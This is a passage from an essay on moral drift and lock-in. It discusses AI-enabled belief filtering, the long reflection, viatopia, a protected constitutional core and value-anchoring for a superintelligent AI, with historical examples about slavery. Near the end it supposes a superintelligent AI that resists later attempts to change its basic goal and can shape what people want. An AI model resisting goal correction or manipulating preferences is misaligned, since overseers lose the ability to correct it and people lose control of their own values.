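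Suppose a pastor asks an AI what more contact with AI will do to his congregation. It answers that members will probably lose their faith unless they use AI to defend it. When he asks for advice, it recommends filters, close monitoring, and lessons that prepare children to resist doubt. Some families follow the advice. If medicine also stops them from ageing, their elders could still be in charge a thousand years later, teaching that the Earth is less than 10,000 years old.

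The adults in this story choose freely, as the valley's widows did, but their choices lead to stagnation instead of drift. The story is also a problem for the hope that reflection will sort out people's values. Many people would keep a belief at the centre of their lives rather than adopt whatever they would believe if they were wiser, and they might switch to an AI that agreed with them.

To the parents, an honest AI that threatens their children's faith looks much like a manipulative one, so they would have their own AI screen it out. This is a problem for the more hopeful view that almost everyone would eventually talk to an honest AI that cared about them, and that it would patiently persuade them. AI companies could refuse to provide such screening, or governments could ban it. Either would mean deciding how much contact with other ideas every family must have, and many countries already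 let parents teach their children at home.

We can only guess how many people would choose this life. Some people leave even very strict communities today. Those who grew up with perfect filters never agreed to them. A guaranteed year outside would give every young adult a chance to choose, though a year may not undo eighteen years of being taught to resist doubt.

Slaveholders would have welcomed these tools. In 1835, postmasters in the American South began refusing to deliver abolitionist pamphlets, and an AI filter would have blocked the ones that got through.

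### Waiting before irreversible steps

Another proposal is to put off the biggest decisions until people have thought for much longer. Hanson's *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea* quotes philosopher Toby Ord's version from *The Precipice*, in which humanity would first make itself safe from catastrophe, then reflect on what it truly wants, and only then try to achieve its potential. Ord says people should be confident enough of their broad aims before each bold step that could lock in much of the future, such as redesigning human biology, though they needn't settle every question first.

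The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Long reflection* lists estimates of how long this might take, from Ord's "centuries (or more)" to the million years MacAskill suggested in 2018. The research agenda excerpted in *Quotes about the long reflection* leaves open whether humanity will ever need such a period and how to carry it out.

MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one version of a broader idea, viatopia. *Viatopia* (Forethought, 2026) describes this as an intermediate state from which society is well placed to reach one of the best possible futures, even if nobody yet knows what that future would look like. Similarly, lost hikers can sensibly climb to higher ground before they know which way to go. Past utopias often look dystopian to later readers, and in *Better Futures* (2025), MacAskill warns that committing to one vision today would be a great mistake.

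The idea has drawn sharp criticism, including from Hanson. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* considers what could go wrong if people tried to carry it out, even in ways its supporters never intended. Somebody would need the power to stop everyone else from taking irreversible steps for centuries. The obvious danger is that such an authority could also prevent people from ending the reflection, and would have a ready excuse to extend its own power.

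Part of the disagreement is about values. A comment on *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* points out that Hanson isn't trying to make the future good by present human standards, so he has little reason to accept the drawbacks of a plan with that aim. But people who share the aim also face a problem, because values change while people reflect. If nothing limits this change, even shifts too small for parents and children to notice could add up over a few thousand years to values that barely resemble the first generation's. The people who made the final decision might then be as alien to those who began the reflection as any future it was meant to avoid.

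A shorter wait before particular steps is easier to defend. Forethought suggests delaying settlement of other star systems, because almost all the resources anyone will ever use lie outside the solar system, and the first division of them could last. A treaty could make claims to these resources conditional on international agreement. Few people would lose much if those claims came fifty years later.

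A rule against irreversible steps need not have blocked the abolition of slavery, since governments could reverse it, as Napoleon did. But slaveholders would certainly have asked for more time to reflect, and enslaved people would never have got back the years they lost to the delay.

### A small protected core

The founders could instead protect a few things strongly and leave everything else open. They might protect what helps later people notice mistakes, such as a free assembly, honest records and the right to leave. MacAskill's similar list for viatopia includes open options, reflection and decision processes in which better arguments win, together with enough stability that nobody can easily overturn them.

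Such a core would have helped abolitionists. From 1836 to 1844, the US House of Representatives set aside petitions against slavery without debating them. A firm guarantee of open debate would have prevented this. But the people who write a core may put the wrong things in it. The US Constitution of 1787, for example, barred amendments before 1808 to its clause protecting the import of slaves.

A core can also fail by growing. Forethought notes that a world that at first agreed only on minimal moral norms might later lock in far more. For example, a ban on brainwashing needs someone to define brainwashing, and that person could gradually extend the definition to unpopular religions. In the valley, the core might instead fail by protecting too little, since it could guarantee that the assembly stays open but not that anybody still wants to argue there.

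One compromise would base the core on human biology. It is meant for a superintelligent AI that learns what people value and then serves those values. The AI could resist later attempts to change its basic goal, so its makers might have only one chance to set it. Tying the goal to present values would give the makers a veto over later changes in values, even after their deaths, but if the goal is tied to nothing, people's values may drift permanently away from present ones.

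Designers could have an AI serve the average values of everyone who has ever lived, but only about one in fourteen of them is alive today, so the average would strongly favour older beliefs, including many prejudices. A compromise is for the AI to serve the values people hold at the time and break ties using evolved human instincts, such as delight in happy children and gardens.

Exact ties between options are rare in ordinary decisions, but they could be common for an AI that can shape what people want, because it could make people equally satisfied with very different futures.

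The compromise also restricts which new values count. The AI would ignore changes that came from addiction, trauma, deception or brain implants. It would count changes from gene editing only if people with the new genes could still live as hunter-gatherers and compete successfully with people without them. For example, if people removed the genes that cause psychopathy, but psychopaths could prosper again among the edited people, the AI would have to keep considering what the missing psychopaths would have wanted. But it could accept an edit that left people able to dehumanise only enemies who had dehumanised others first, as long as unedited rivals didn't outcompete the edited people.

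This would not have blocked abolition, which changed people's culture and not their genes. For the same reason, it would do little to limit cultural drift. It is also odd to base morality so heavily on what helped people survive on the savannah, since cruelty can help people survive too.

The grief drug would be a difficult case. Presumably the AI would ask what the fifth generation would want without it, much as it would with heroin. But the compromise also discounts values that come from illness, so an antidepressant can count as restoring a person's real wishes. The fifth generation could say that their drug does the same, and the AI would have to decide whether a year of mourning is an illness.
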